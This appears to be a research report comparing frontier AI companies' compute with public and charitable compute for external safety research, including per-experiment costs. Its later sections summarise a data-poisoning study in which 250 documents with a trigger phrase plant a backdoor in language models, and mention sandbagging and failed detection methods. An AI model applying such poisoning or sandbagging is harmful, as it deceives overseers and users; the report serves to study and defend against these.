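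| Isambard-AI | From August 2025 | 5,448 | 47.7 million | High |
| Dawn | End of 2025 | 500 to 1,000 | 4 to 9 million | Medium |
| Zenith | From August 2026 | 1,400 to 3,000 | 12 to 26 million | Low |
| NAIRR pilot's public machines | Spring 2024 | 3,800 to 5,000 | 33 to 44 million | High |
| The same machines without Summit | End of 2024 | about 480 | 4.2 million | High |
| Harvard, Kempner cluster | 2026 | about 900 | 7.9 million | Medium |
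| Texas A&M | Mid-2025 | about 760 | 6.7 million | Medium |
| New York, Empire AI Beta | August 2026 | about 730 | 6.4 million | High |
| Stanford, Marlowe | From January 2025 | 248 | 2.2 million | High |
| Stanford, HAI cluster | From autumn 2024 | 40 | 0.35 million | High |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | 2023 to 2026 | 81, or 25 if it shrank | 0.71 or 0.22 million | Medium |
| Charities' grants, all safety work | 2026 | 3,000 to 9,000 | 26 to 79 million | Low |
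| Nvidia's pledge to British safety research | Not yet started | 1,300 to 2,400 | 11 to 21 million | Low |

The table's figures for the five developers are year-end rates. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily during 2025, it could have supplied only about 7.9 billion hours that year, half its figure in the table.

The outside rows don't add up to a meaningful total, because they mix machines with money and cover different years.

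### Ratios for like quantities

| Company side, end of 2025 | Outside side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet | Isambard-AI | 320 to 1 |
| OpenAI's fleet | Marlowe | 7,000 to 1 |
| OpenAI's fleet | Center for AI Safety cluster, 256 A100s | 21,500 to 1 |
| Five developers' fleets, 6.1 million | Isambard-AI and Dawn, 5,950 to 6,450 | about 1,000 to 1 |
| Research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, 2.5 million | Public awards to AI research in the US and UK, 1,000 to 3,000 | 830 to 2,500 to 1 |
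| Safety research at the same three, 150,000 | Outside safety research, 1,800 to 5,100 | 30 to 85 to 1 |

If the Center for AI Safety's cluster now has 80 GPUs, OpenAI's advantage over it is 69,000 to 1.

The safety ratio is the smallest because companies use most of their compute for other work, while charities fund safety directly. It is also the least certain. The 150,000 comes from applying Anthropic's 6 percent to all three companies' research compute. At 1 percent the ratio would be 5 to 14, and at 20 percent it would be 100 to 280. The outside figure combines the public safety estimate, most of which is AISI's, with the compute that charities probably bought in 2025. Their donors gave about $570 million that year. If 4 to 10 percent of that had gone to compute at $1.70 per H100-hour, the October 2025 contract price, it would have kept 1,500 to 3,800 H100s running all year.

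### How far each choice moves the ratio

Each row below starts from OpenAI's 320 to 1 advantage over Isambard-AI and changes one thing.

| Change | Ratio |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling | about 190 |
| Low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval | 230 to 400 |
| OpenAI's fleet estimated from its cloud bill | 300 |
| Microsoft's chips running OpenAI's models added | up to 400 |
| Only OpenAI's research compute counted | 165 |
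| Chips counted one for one, ignoring speed | 200 |
| Isambard-AI's 21 exaFLOPS read as a dense speed | 165 |
| Hours available during 2025 | 380 |
| Isambard-AI discounted for 30 percent idle time, OpenAI not | 460 |
| Only hours in Britain's two large academic calls counted | 950 to 1,900 |
| All five developers instead of OpenAI | 1,130 |
| End of 2024 instead of end of 2025 | 2,300 |
| End of 2026 | about 1,100 |

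Uncertainty about the size of OpenAI's fleet affects the ratio less than the choice of date or of which academic capacity to count. Going from one end of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval to the other changes the ratio by a factor of 1.7, while counting only the hours academics can win, rather than the machine's full capacity, changes it by a factor of three to six. The choice of date changes it even more. Whether OpenAI had 1.5 or 2 million H100e is worth debating only after those two choices are agreed.

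Three of the rows are mistakes rather than choices: counting chips one for one, reading a sparse speed as a dense one, and discounting only one side for idle time. Confusing sparse and dense speeds is the easiest mistake to make because careful people use both conventions. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial website, converts H100s into AI exaFLOPS at the sparse rate of 3,958 teraFLOPS each. That rate is right for comparisons with the British government's figures, but it is twice Epoch AI's dense rate of 1,979.

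Combining legitimate choices can produce very different ratios. Using only the research half of the low end of OpenAI's interval gives about 115 to 1. Using the high end, adding Microsoft's chips and counting only one large academic call gives about 3,000 to 1. A ratio is therefore close to useless unless it is quoted with its two quantities and its date.

### From 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's disclosures begin at the end of 2023, so estimates for 2022 are rougher. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, or roughly 8,000 H100e. OpenAI presumably had other chips for experiments and customers, so this is a minimum for its 2022 fleet. Its later growth implies a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, and dividing that by four, its annual growth factor in the following years, gives about 26,000 at the end of 2022.

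Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100e of AI chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, and that 2025's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. These figures imply a stock of about 6.7 million at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2023. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, so if other chip makers grew as fast, the stock at the end of 2022 was at most about 350,000 H100e. Rounding in the inputs could easily move that limit to 200,000 or 500,000. Either way, OpenAI alone had several times as much by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's breakdown by owner can't be used for 2022, because it is very unsure how many Nvidia chips most hyperscalers bought before 2024.

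| End of year | OpenAI (H100e) | OpenAI ÷ Isambard-AI | OpenAI ÷ NAIRR pilot's original public machines | OpenAI ÷ Center for AI Safety cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,000 to 26,000 | not built | not started | 100 to 320 |
| 2023 | 103,000 | not built | not started | 1,300 |
| 2024 | 384,000 | 2,300 | 800 | 4,700 |
| 2025 | 1.74 million | 320 | no total | 21,500 or 69,000 |
| 2026 | about 6 million | 1,100 | no total | 74,000 or 240,000 |

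(The 2022 ratios use the cluster's size in March 2023, and the larger ones for 2025 and 2026 assume 80 GPUs.)

In the Center for AI Safety's column, OpenAI's advantage grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, even assuming the charity kept all 256 GPUs.

The compute available through the NAIRR pilot fell during 2024. In spring, the pilot's public machines had about 3,800 H100 equivalents, while OpenAI probably had about 150,000, or 40 times as much. By the end of the year, the ratio was 800. OpenAI's growth explains a factor of about 2.5 of this increase, and the closure of the Summit supercomputer explains a factor of about 8. Including federal machines that joined later would lower the ratio of 800, but nobody has published their total compute.

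Donors made up part of the shortfall. Nvidia gave researchers in the pilot dedicated use of at least four DGX servers for at least a month, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). At eight GPUs per server, that is at least 32 GPUs and about 23,000 GPU-hours. NSF has also started a $100 million programme that will first support 10 regional hubs, according to Bennet's *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (2026). If NSF spread the money over five years and the hubs spent all of it on H100 time at the March 2026 price, it would pay for about 970 chips running continuously. That would be twice what Summit left behind, and well under a thousandth of OpenAI's fleet.

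By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025, Meta Superintelligence Labs' 4-fold, DeepMind's 3.8-fold and SpaceXAI's 3.1-fold. Including OpenAI, the five developers' combined compute grew 4.2-fold, from about 1.5 million to 6.1 million H100e, while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI's fourfold growth is therefore fairly representative of the group, although the 2024 estimates for the other four are based on little evidence.

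### Who owns the largest machines

Data on single machines cover a longer period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each was at least 1 percent as fast as the fastest one running when it opened. Pilz and colleagues ran automated web searches over successive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked each candidate by hand. They calculated growth rates from the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened.

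The computing power of the fastest company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the fastest public ones 1.9-fold, where "public" means owned by a government or university. Companies' share of all the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 to about 15 percent, with joint projects making up the rest. By both measures, the gap widened by about 40 percent a year, since 2.7 divided by 1.9 is about 1.4, and the ratio of company to public compute rose eightfold in six years, from 0.7 to 5.3.

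The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing, with about half of Meta's compute and none of Apple's. Governments publish more than companies do, so the true public share is probably lower than 15 percent, perhaps much lower. The American machines in the data total 850,000 H100e, about three-quarters of the dataset, so a 15 percent public share is roughly 170,000 H100e. If the dataset already included every public machine and everything missing belonged to companies, the public share would be only 1.5 to 3 percent. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how far off the 15 percent figure could be. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size, since better coverage of companies would only strengthen the trend.

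These shares also classify machines by owner, although universities can rent time on company machines. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips even briefly can cost more than academics can afford. Conversely, academics have almost no access to El Capitan, the largest public machine in March 2025, which had only 22 percent of the speed of xAI's Colossus.

Companies have sped up since. Pilz and colleagues extended the trend and expected the leading machine of June 2026 to have about 500,000 H100e, but Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million by the middle of that year.

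### Growth rates and the British plan

DSIT aims for AIRR to reach 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, 20 times its 2025 capacity. To meet that target, capacity would have to grow by a factor of 20^(1/5), or about 1.8, each year. The table compares this with other growth rates.

| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five frontier developers | 2025 | 4.2× |
| OpenAI | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1× |
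| World stock of AI chips | 2025 | about 3× |
| Fastest company supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.7× |
| Fastest public supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 1.9× |
| AIRR, planned | 2025 to 2030 | 1.8× |
| GPUs behind the median language-processing paper | 2020 to 2025 | 1.7× |
| Kempner cluster | 2023 to 2026 | 1.3× |
| Leading American universities | Shu and colleagues' estimate | 1.2× |
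| Center for AI Safety cluster | 2023 to 2026 | 1.0×, or 0.7× if it shrank |

The gap widens by a factor equal to the company's growth in computing power divided by the outside source's growth. The plan would therefore keep the gap between Britain and OpenAI from widening only if OpenAI's computing power grew no faster than 1.8-fold a year.

| OpenAI's growth per year to 2030 | How much the 2025 gap with AIRR widens |
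|---|---|
| 1.8× | not at all |
| 2× | 1.6 times |
| 2.5× | 5 times |
| 3× | 12 times |
| 4× | 51 times |

The last row is unlikely. Epoch AI argues that a developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's chip stock only until the developer has most of that stock, which could happen within a few years. Fourfold growth after that, it argues, would need an economic transformation. A factor between 2 and 3 seems more plausible to 2030, but this is a guess, and recent forecasts for the industry have mostly been too low.

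DSIT expects its yearly investment to rise to over £300 million in 2029, and its largest planned machine opens only partly in 2028. AIRR will probably grow much more slowly than 1.8-fold a year until then and have to catch up at the end. It had about 7,000 to 8,500 H100e at the end of 2026, only 10 to 40 percent more than a year earlier. If the government counted the 420 exaFLOPS at 4-bit precision, the real growth would be about 1.6-fold a year.

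DSIT's roadmap expects demand for compute at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, 500 times the growth it plans for AIRR. Technopolis, a consultancy the government hired, forecasts slower growth. It expects British demand for AI compute to rise from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year now to 1.1 trillion by 2031, about a doubling each year (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). On that forecast, AIRR would slowly fall behind even British demand.

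Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 percent of Britain's current demand. That can't be 15 percent of the 33 billion hours, because supplying that many would take about 100 machines the size of Isambard-AI. The figure may come from its survey of users, which Technopolis says probably over-represents people who already use national machines.

### When the gap narrowed

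The clearest exception to the widening trend came in 2025, when Isambard-AI grew from 168 chips to 5,448. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* describes it as more powerful than all of Britain's other supercomputers combined. OpenAI's advantage over the machine fell from 2,300 times to 320 times that year, even though OpenAI's own computing power grew more than fourfold.

Much of that improvement comes from counting only Isambard-AI. Dawn was already running at the end of 2024, and with both machines counted, the ratio was between 330 and 570 then and between 270 and 290 a year later. The gap therefore narrowed by a factor of 1.2 to 2 instead of 7. By the end of 2026 the ratio had risen to between 700 and 860, despite Zenith.

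Public computing power grows in jumps, while companies add chips continually. A new public machine can narrow the gap sharply, but the gap then starts to widen again. At fourfold annual growth, OpenAI would offset a public machine 32 times as large as its predecessor in two and a half years. Public machines are slipping even in the world supercomputer ranking, which leaves out most company machines. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th place and Dawn from 92nd to 117th between November 2025 and November 2026. Retirements widen the gap further. In July 2025, DSIT warned that most of Britain's public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

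The same thing happened on a smaller scale at Stanford. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's fleet was 9,600 times as large as the university's HAI cluster, which had 40 H100s. Marlowe opened a few weeks later with 248 more, and by the end of 2025 the ratio had fallen to about 6,100, even though OpenAI's fleet had quadrupled.

Pilz and colleagues list Frontier, a US government machine at Oak Ridge, as the leading AI supercomputer in June 2022 and June 2023, with about 14,600 H100e. That was nearly twice the reported size of the cluster that trained GPT-4. Company machines missing from the data could have been larger, and Frontier was never mainly an AI machine. Still, in 2022 the government owned hardware on the scale of the frontier developers', though outside AI researchers lacked time on it.

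Charitable money also grew about as fast as OpenAI's spending in 2026. Donors to safety research expected to give $1.85 billion, 3.2 times as much as in 2025, while OpenAI planned to raise its compute spending from $16.3 billion to $50 billion, or 3.1 times. OpenAI's compute budget went from 29 times the donors' total to 27 times. This is a weak case of narrowing, for three reasons:

- With the lower estimate of $1.33 billion, which counts only Coefficient Giving's AI grants, giving grew only 2.3-fold and the gap widened.
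- Anthropic outpaced both. It spent nearly $19 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. If its fourth quarter merely matched its third, it will have spent more than four times its 2025 compute bill.
- After the rise in rental prices, 3.2 times as much money buys a charity only about 2.3 times as many hours. OpenAI's fleet probably grew about 3.4-fold.

A developer's compute can also shrink. Google's rental of computing power from SpaceX would cut SpaceXAI's lead over Isambard-AI from about 200 times to about 150, unless new chips at Colossus 2 made up the difference. But Google also has a frontier developer, so the rental does not narrow the gap between outside researchers and the five developers as a group.

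## Judging what external safety research can do with this compute

OpenAI's fleet could supply a Stanford safety group's compute for a year in 83 seconds, but the group could still do useful work because many safety experiments are small. Among recent papers that publish their compute, or enough detail to estimate it, the compute used ranges from about 50 to roughly 200,000 H100-hours. On four A100s, the smallest project would take two days and the largest about 18 years.

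### What each kind of experiment costs

Studying the internals of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can take very little compute. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), researchers trained adapters, small add-on networks that help a model describe its own internal signals in words. Training one adapter for a model of about 70 billion parameters took 9 to 15 hours on three A100s. The whole study used 180 to 220 A100-hours, or 57 to 70 H100-hours.

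Researchers need more compute when they also build and check the tools. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined the field's tests for comparing these autoencoders. Training 16 of them took 84 H100-hours, but testing them repeatedly at different stages of training took 500 to 650 H100-hours. The listed experiments total 700 to 850 H100-hours, and the estimate for the whole project is two to three times that. Each experiment fitted on one H100. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which studies a related tool, reports 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours, excluding exploratory work.

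Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) compared ways of fine-tuning models on pairs of better and worse answers. Each setting took three to six hours on eight A100s, for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Together, the experiments used 651 GPU-days, equivalent to about 5,000 H100-hours. A smaller set of alignment experiments in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used 153 A100-hours.

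In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts can take much of the compute. In the adapter study, Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, produced 1,521 tokens a second on A100 hardware. At that rate, a training run with 500 rounds of 512 attempts, each 2,000 tokens long, would take 94 A100-hours, or about 30 H100-hours, to generate its 512 million tokens, before any scoring or training. A 70-billion-parameter model would need nearly nine times as much compute.

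Few safety papers publish their total compute for reinforcement learning. The closest example is *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which describes a related method called solver-auditor training. Each run used two H100s, and some used a third for testing, so a run lasting a full day would take 48 to 72 H100-hours.

Researchers who test a model through a company's interface pay in dollars. In the adapter study, having Claude Sonnet write 840,000 short topic descriptions cost about $300. Testing an agent costs far more, because each attempt can run to millions of tokens. In the hypothetical hacking test priced earlier, one attempt would cost $10, about the same as 28,000 of those descriptions. Testing five models thoroughly would cost $100,000.

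Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, starts from an untrained model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) mixes short reflections into the training text to shape a model's character from the start. Each run took 790 GPU-hours for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 6,300 for a 3-billion-parameter model, on the same kind of chip as Isambard-AI's. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. That took 15,632 H100-hours per model, or about five days on 128 H100s. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material, over ten times as many as earlier safeguards withstood.

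These runs suggest a simple formula:

H100-hours = 4.1 to 5.3 × parameters (billions) × training tokens (billions)

The model in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on 550 billion tokens, and 15,632 ÷ (6.9 × 550) is 4.1. The two persona models give 4.2 and 4.6. The top of the range comes from a project, described below, by the independent research group Geodesic Research. A one-billion-parameter model in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a study of how models memorise text, gives a higher figure, about 7, so the formula's estimates may be too low for very small models.

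| Experiment | H100-hours | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Internals: *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* | 57 to 70 | 2 days |
| Internals: *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | 1,400 to 2,600 | 7 to 12 weeks |
| Fine-tuning: *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* | about 50 | under 2 days |
| Fine-tuning: *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* | about 5,000 | 5 months |
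| Reinforcement learning: invented run, generation only | about 30 | 1 day |
| Pretraining, 1.7 billion parameters: *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 790 | 4 weeks |
| Pretraining, 3 billion parameters: *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 6,300 | 7 months |
| Pretraining, 6.9 billion parameters: O'Brien and colleagues | 15,632 | 17 months |

A budget based only on the final run will be far too small. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025), which is not a safety paper, reports that the final fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model took about 80 GPU-hours, or 2 percent of the roughly 3,700 GPU-hours the project used across three computing services. A reasonable minimum budget is two or three times the compute needed for all the experiments a paper will report, which was the ratio in the autoencoder study.

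### Pretraining on a university's GPUs

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long academics would need to pretrain well-known models. They timed a few training steps on each set of GPUs with up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods, then extrapolated to the full run. The table gives their shortest estimated times, in days, for Pythia, a family of open models built for research.

| Parameters | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 4 H100s | 8 H100s |
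|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 31 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 69 | 32 |

The typical academic in the survey could use four GPUs for days at a time, enough to train the smallest model. The best-equipped could train the one-billion-parameter model. Only 17 percent of respondents did any pretraining, always of models with fewer than a billion parameters, while 57 percent analysed existing models.

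These times are shorter than the formula predicts. The largest Pythia model here was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so 32 days on eight H100s is 3 H100-hours per unit instead of 4 to 5. A projection from a few well-tuned steps leaves out crashes, restarts and pauses for testing.

The table also shows that H100e can undercount A100s. Four H100s trained the three largest models 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as four A100s, although their peak speed is 3.2 times as high. For pretraining at this scale, an A100 was therefore worth 0.41 to 0.44 of an H100, rather than the 0.32 that H100e assigns it. A university that has only A100s can train about a third more than its H100e total suggests.

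### The data-poisoning study

The most ambitious pretraining experiment in outside safety research was done partly by a frontier company. AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, worked with Anthropic on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The study measured how many malicious documents an attacker must add to a model's training text to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. Earlier work had assumed that attackers would need a fixed percentage of the text, which for a large model would be an impractical number of documents.

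The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained every combination three times from different random starting points. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The attack worked if the finished model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

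The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens.

Souly and colleagues don't publish GPU-hours, but the formula gives an estimate.

| Parameters | Tokens per model | Models | Estimated H100-hours |
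|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 27 | 900 to 1,200 |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 27 | 10,000 to 13,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 9 | 36,000 to 47,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 9 | 125,000 to 161,000 |
| Total | | 72 | 172,000 to 223,000 |

The total equals 20 to 25 H100s running all year and would cost about $400,000 to $520,000 at the March 2026 contract price. It is less than half a percent of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year, and OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied it in six to eight minutes. The nine largest models account for nearly three-quarters of the hours. The 54 smallest account for under 7 percent, which is less compute than a single model in *Deep Ignorance* used, so a group with modest compute could have found most of the pattern.

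How much of this ran on public machines is unclear. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, and the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* both include the study among work done on Isambard-AI. The paper thanks the Isambard-AI team but does not link the machine to particular runs. Javier Rando, who holds positions at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, conducted the 72-model experiment with advice from two Anthropic researchers. Isambard-AI had only 168 chips until the summer before the paper appeared, and the estimated total compute would have kept all of them busy for six to eight weeks. The 72 models may well have run on Anthropic's computers.

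The public contribution is clearer for a second set of experiments, which ran on Baskerville, the university machine at Birmingham. The researchers restarted a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model halfway through its original training and trained it on poisoned text that made it switch from English to German. A restart of 300 steps repeats 0.2 percent of the full run and would take about 20 H100-hours. The researchers could do this only because Pythia's developers had released the code and the saved intermediate versions of the model.

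Geodesic's project on Isambard-AI is a better example of public compute supporting pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that reads many stories about dangerous AI becomes more dangerous itself. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models at about 20,000 GPU-hours each, or about $47,000 each at the March 2026 contract price. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, roughly 1 percent of the text, cut the rate at which a model chose the harmful option in test scenarios from 45 to 9 percent. After both models received the same further training to be helpful and safe, the rates were 34 percent without the synthetic documents and 9 percent with them.

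This project used two methods that would save later researchers compute. It got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, a stage that takes about 2,000 GPU-hours. It also avoided a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours by using a baseline model released with *Deep Ignorance*.

Projects of this size are ordinary on Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol reports 180,000 GPU-hours for a project on first-person video, over half a million for a set of British language models, and access to a million GPU-hours for a company building a dementia model. The largest award in the AI Open Access call, 1.4 million hours, would have been enough for six to eight data-poisoning studies. The 10,000-hour limit on Gateway projects would not have been enough for one of Tice and colleagues' models.

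### Which questions need a frontier model

Small models are good for studying cause and effect, such as whether a change in the training data alters behaviour, whether a safeguard survives tampering, or whether a measuring tool is reliable. These studies require training several versions that differ in one respect, which nobody outside a company could afford at frontier size. Open-weight models don't remove the need to pretrain, because their makers rarely release the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

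Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, quotes the machine learning researcher Ben Recht's complaint that "small innovations on small models have no relevance or impact". Geodesic's work is a counterexample, since the University of Bristol reports that OpenAI has used the group's synthetic datasets in its own experiments. But that is only one case, and research on data poisoning gives reason for caution. Souly and colleagues found that a small amount of safety training almost completely removed the backdoor from their Pythia model. They also cite an earlier finding by Hubinger and colleagues that backdoors survive safety training more often in larger models, so a researcher who studied only small models would overestimate how well safety training works against backdoors.

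The best protection against this mistake is to train models of several sizes and look for a trend. The data-poisoning result is persuasive because the number of poisoned documents needed stayed the same while the models grew more than twentyfold. Even so, frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested, and Anthropic notes that the study covered only simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

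Other questions can only be answered by studying a particular model, such as whether a new release can break into a company's network or whether it deliberately underperforms on tests, known as sandbagging. An AISI talk listed in Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* describes a contest in which one team tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging. None was reliable, and the more effective ones needed a depth of access that outside testers often lack.

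Questions about abilities that only recent models have, such as working for hours without help, fall between these two groups. Researchers can often study these questions with a large open-weight model instead of a private one. By Mozilla's measure, open-weight models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after private models do. Hardware limits this work more than the delay does. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would need the memory of 13 H100s, and the typical academic has four GPUs.

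### Is the main limit compute, access or people?

People who test frontier models before release often describe their problem as a lack of compute. In July 2026, testers told Axios that tests good enough to probe a model's hacking skills were becoming too expensive to build and run (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often shared one rate-limited connection to a new model, and some had days for work that used to take weeks.

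Money would solve only part of that, because the company decides how fast testers can use the model and how long they have before launch. The hypothetical hacking test, with 20 tasks and 100 attempts at each, uses 4 billion tokens per model. If five testers equally shared a connection limited to a million tokens a minute, each would get 200,000 a minute and need two weeks to finish. With only five days before launch, even a tester with unlimited funds would complete about a third of the test.

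Some testing costs have little to do with chips. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder test built on unpublished software flaws. Such a flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders. Ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million, which is one to two times the estimated compute cost of the whole data-poisoning study.

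A lack of compute is a more convincing explanation for the limits on pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 compute contract. They stopped improving their models once the models scored 50 percent on a biology test, and saved the rest of the budget for experiments on filtering. They didn't need anyone's permission to train larger models, and a larger contract would have let them do so.

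People who see access as the main limit argue that philanthropy could cover the rising cost of using AI if companies sold outsiders their best models, including unreleased ones, at no markup. This is plausible if the aim is to equip a limited number of outsiders about as well as insiders, because a tenth of what the field's donors expect to give in 2026 would buy 1,000 researchers as much compute as Anthropic's fellows get. But donors could not match the companies' total use of their own models, because OpenAI alone plans to spend 27 times as much on compute as those donors expect to give for all purposes.

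The argument depends on the companies agreeing to sell. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, testers have to stay on good terms with developers and work within the short deadlines and usage caps. Governments can also cut access. Hazell reports that in June 2026 a US export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, and that the company withdrew both from all customers days after their launch. One of them, Fable 5, was on sale again by September, when Mozilla listed its price.

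The main reply to the access argument is that outsiders can use open-weight models. If these trail the best released models by only four months, an outsider can study almost any general behaviour soon after it appears. Open-weight models are well suited to research on methods but poorly suited to checking a company's claims about its own product. The lag is also measured against released models, so if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, outsiders will fall further behind the real frontier even if the measured lag stays the same. Companies could also stop releasing open weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that companies change their minds about releasing parameters, as Meta has.

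Companies have legitimate reasons to refuse some requests for access, because a model without its safeguards could help an attacker, and a copy of its parameters would be valuable to a thief. Those reasons apply much less when a known testing group asks to use a model on the company's own machines without a usage cap.

The argument that people are the scarcest resource is based partly on pay. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, and argues that the companies with the most compute probably have the best researchers too. At the March 2026 contract price, $350,000 would keep 17 H100s running for a year, which is over 13 times the capacity of four A100s. For a small group that studies open-weight models, a researcher at the market rate would therefore cost far more than the chips.

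Skilled researchers also need fewer chips. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the Pythia models trained 4.3 times as fast, on average, with well-chosen settings as with the default ones. Pretraining the one-billion-parameter model on four A100s took 18 days instead of 41. A group without that skill would need more than twice as many GPUs to run the same experiment in the same time.

Two facts are evidence against a general shortage of people. AISI's Alignment Project received over 800 applications and funded 60, which suggests there are more willing researchers than grants, even if many proposals were weak. AI agents can also now do much of the work. AISI says in its programme entry for the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing summit that coding agents have sped up its research. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to write and review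 code, then inspected parts of the code and reran experiments whose results looked inconsistent.

AI agents let funders buy research labour, which makes the staff shortage easier to fix but worsens the shortages of computing power and model access. A researcher whose agents prepare five experiments a day instead of one a week will fill four GPUs almost immediately. The best agents also run on the newest private models, which company employees can use first. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and notice when the results are wrong, so experienced researchers become more valuable as agents do more of the coding.

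The main limit on external safety research therefore depends on the type of work. For testing new frontier models, it is access, which no grant can buy. For pretraining, it is compute. For studies of small open-weight models, a few thousand GPU-hours is usually enough and skilled people have been harder to get, though AI agents are making compute more of a constraint there too.

### What a shared facility would add

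Konwinski proposes a research commons, a joint institution that would give academics frontier-scale compute, state-of-the-art models and support staff. Governments, charities and companies would fund it. He doesn't say how many GPUs it would have. He accepts that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but argues that scarcity might push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. The commons would serve AI research in general, so safety would get only a share.

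One way to judge the size of this compute is to estimate how much external safety research could use. The table describes a hypothetical year, with costs per project from the papers above.

| Work | Projects | H100-hours each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internals of open-weight models | 400 | 2,500 | 1 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 200 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| Pretraining, three models of 6.9 billion parameters | 50 | 60,000 | 3 million |
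| Pretraining on the scale of the data-poisoning study | 10 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| All | 660 | | 7 million |

Tripling the total to allow for failed and exploratory runs gives 21 million H100-hours, or about 2,400 H100s running all year. That would cost $49 million at the March contract price, almost exactly what Nvidia has promised British safety researchers each year. Charities probably pay for more than that already, between 3,000 and 9,000 H100s. If so, the total supply is adequate for this kind of work, and the problem is that it is split into small pieces. Training a model in *Deep Ignorance* took 128 linked GPUs for five days, which a hundred groups with four GPUs each cannot provide.

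The hypothetical year leaves out large tests of agents and work on the biggest open-weight models. Either could easily use more compute than everything in the table, so a facility meant for them would have to be larger.

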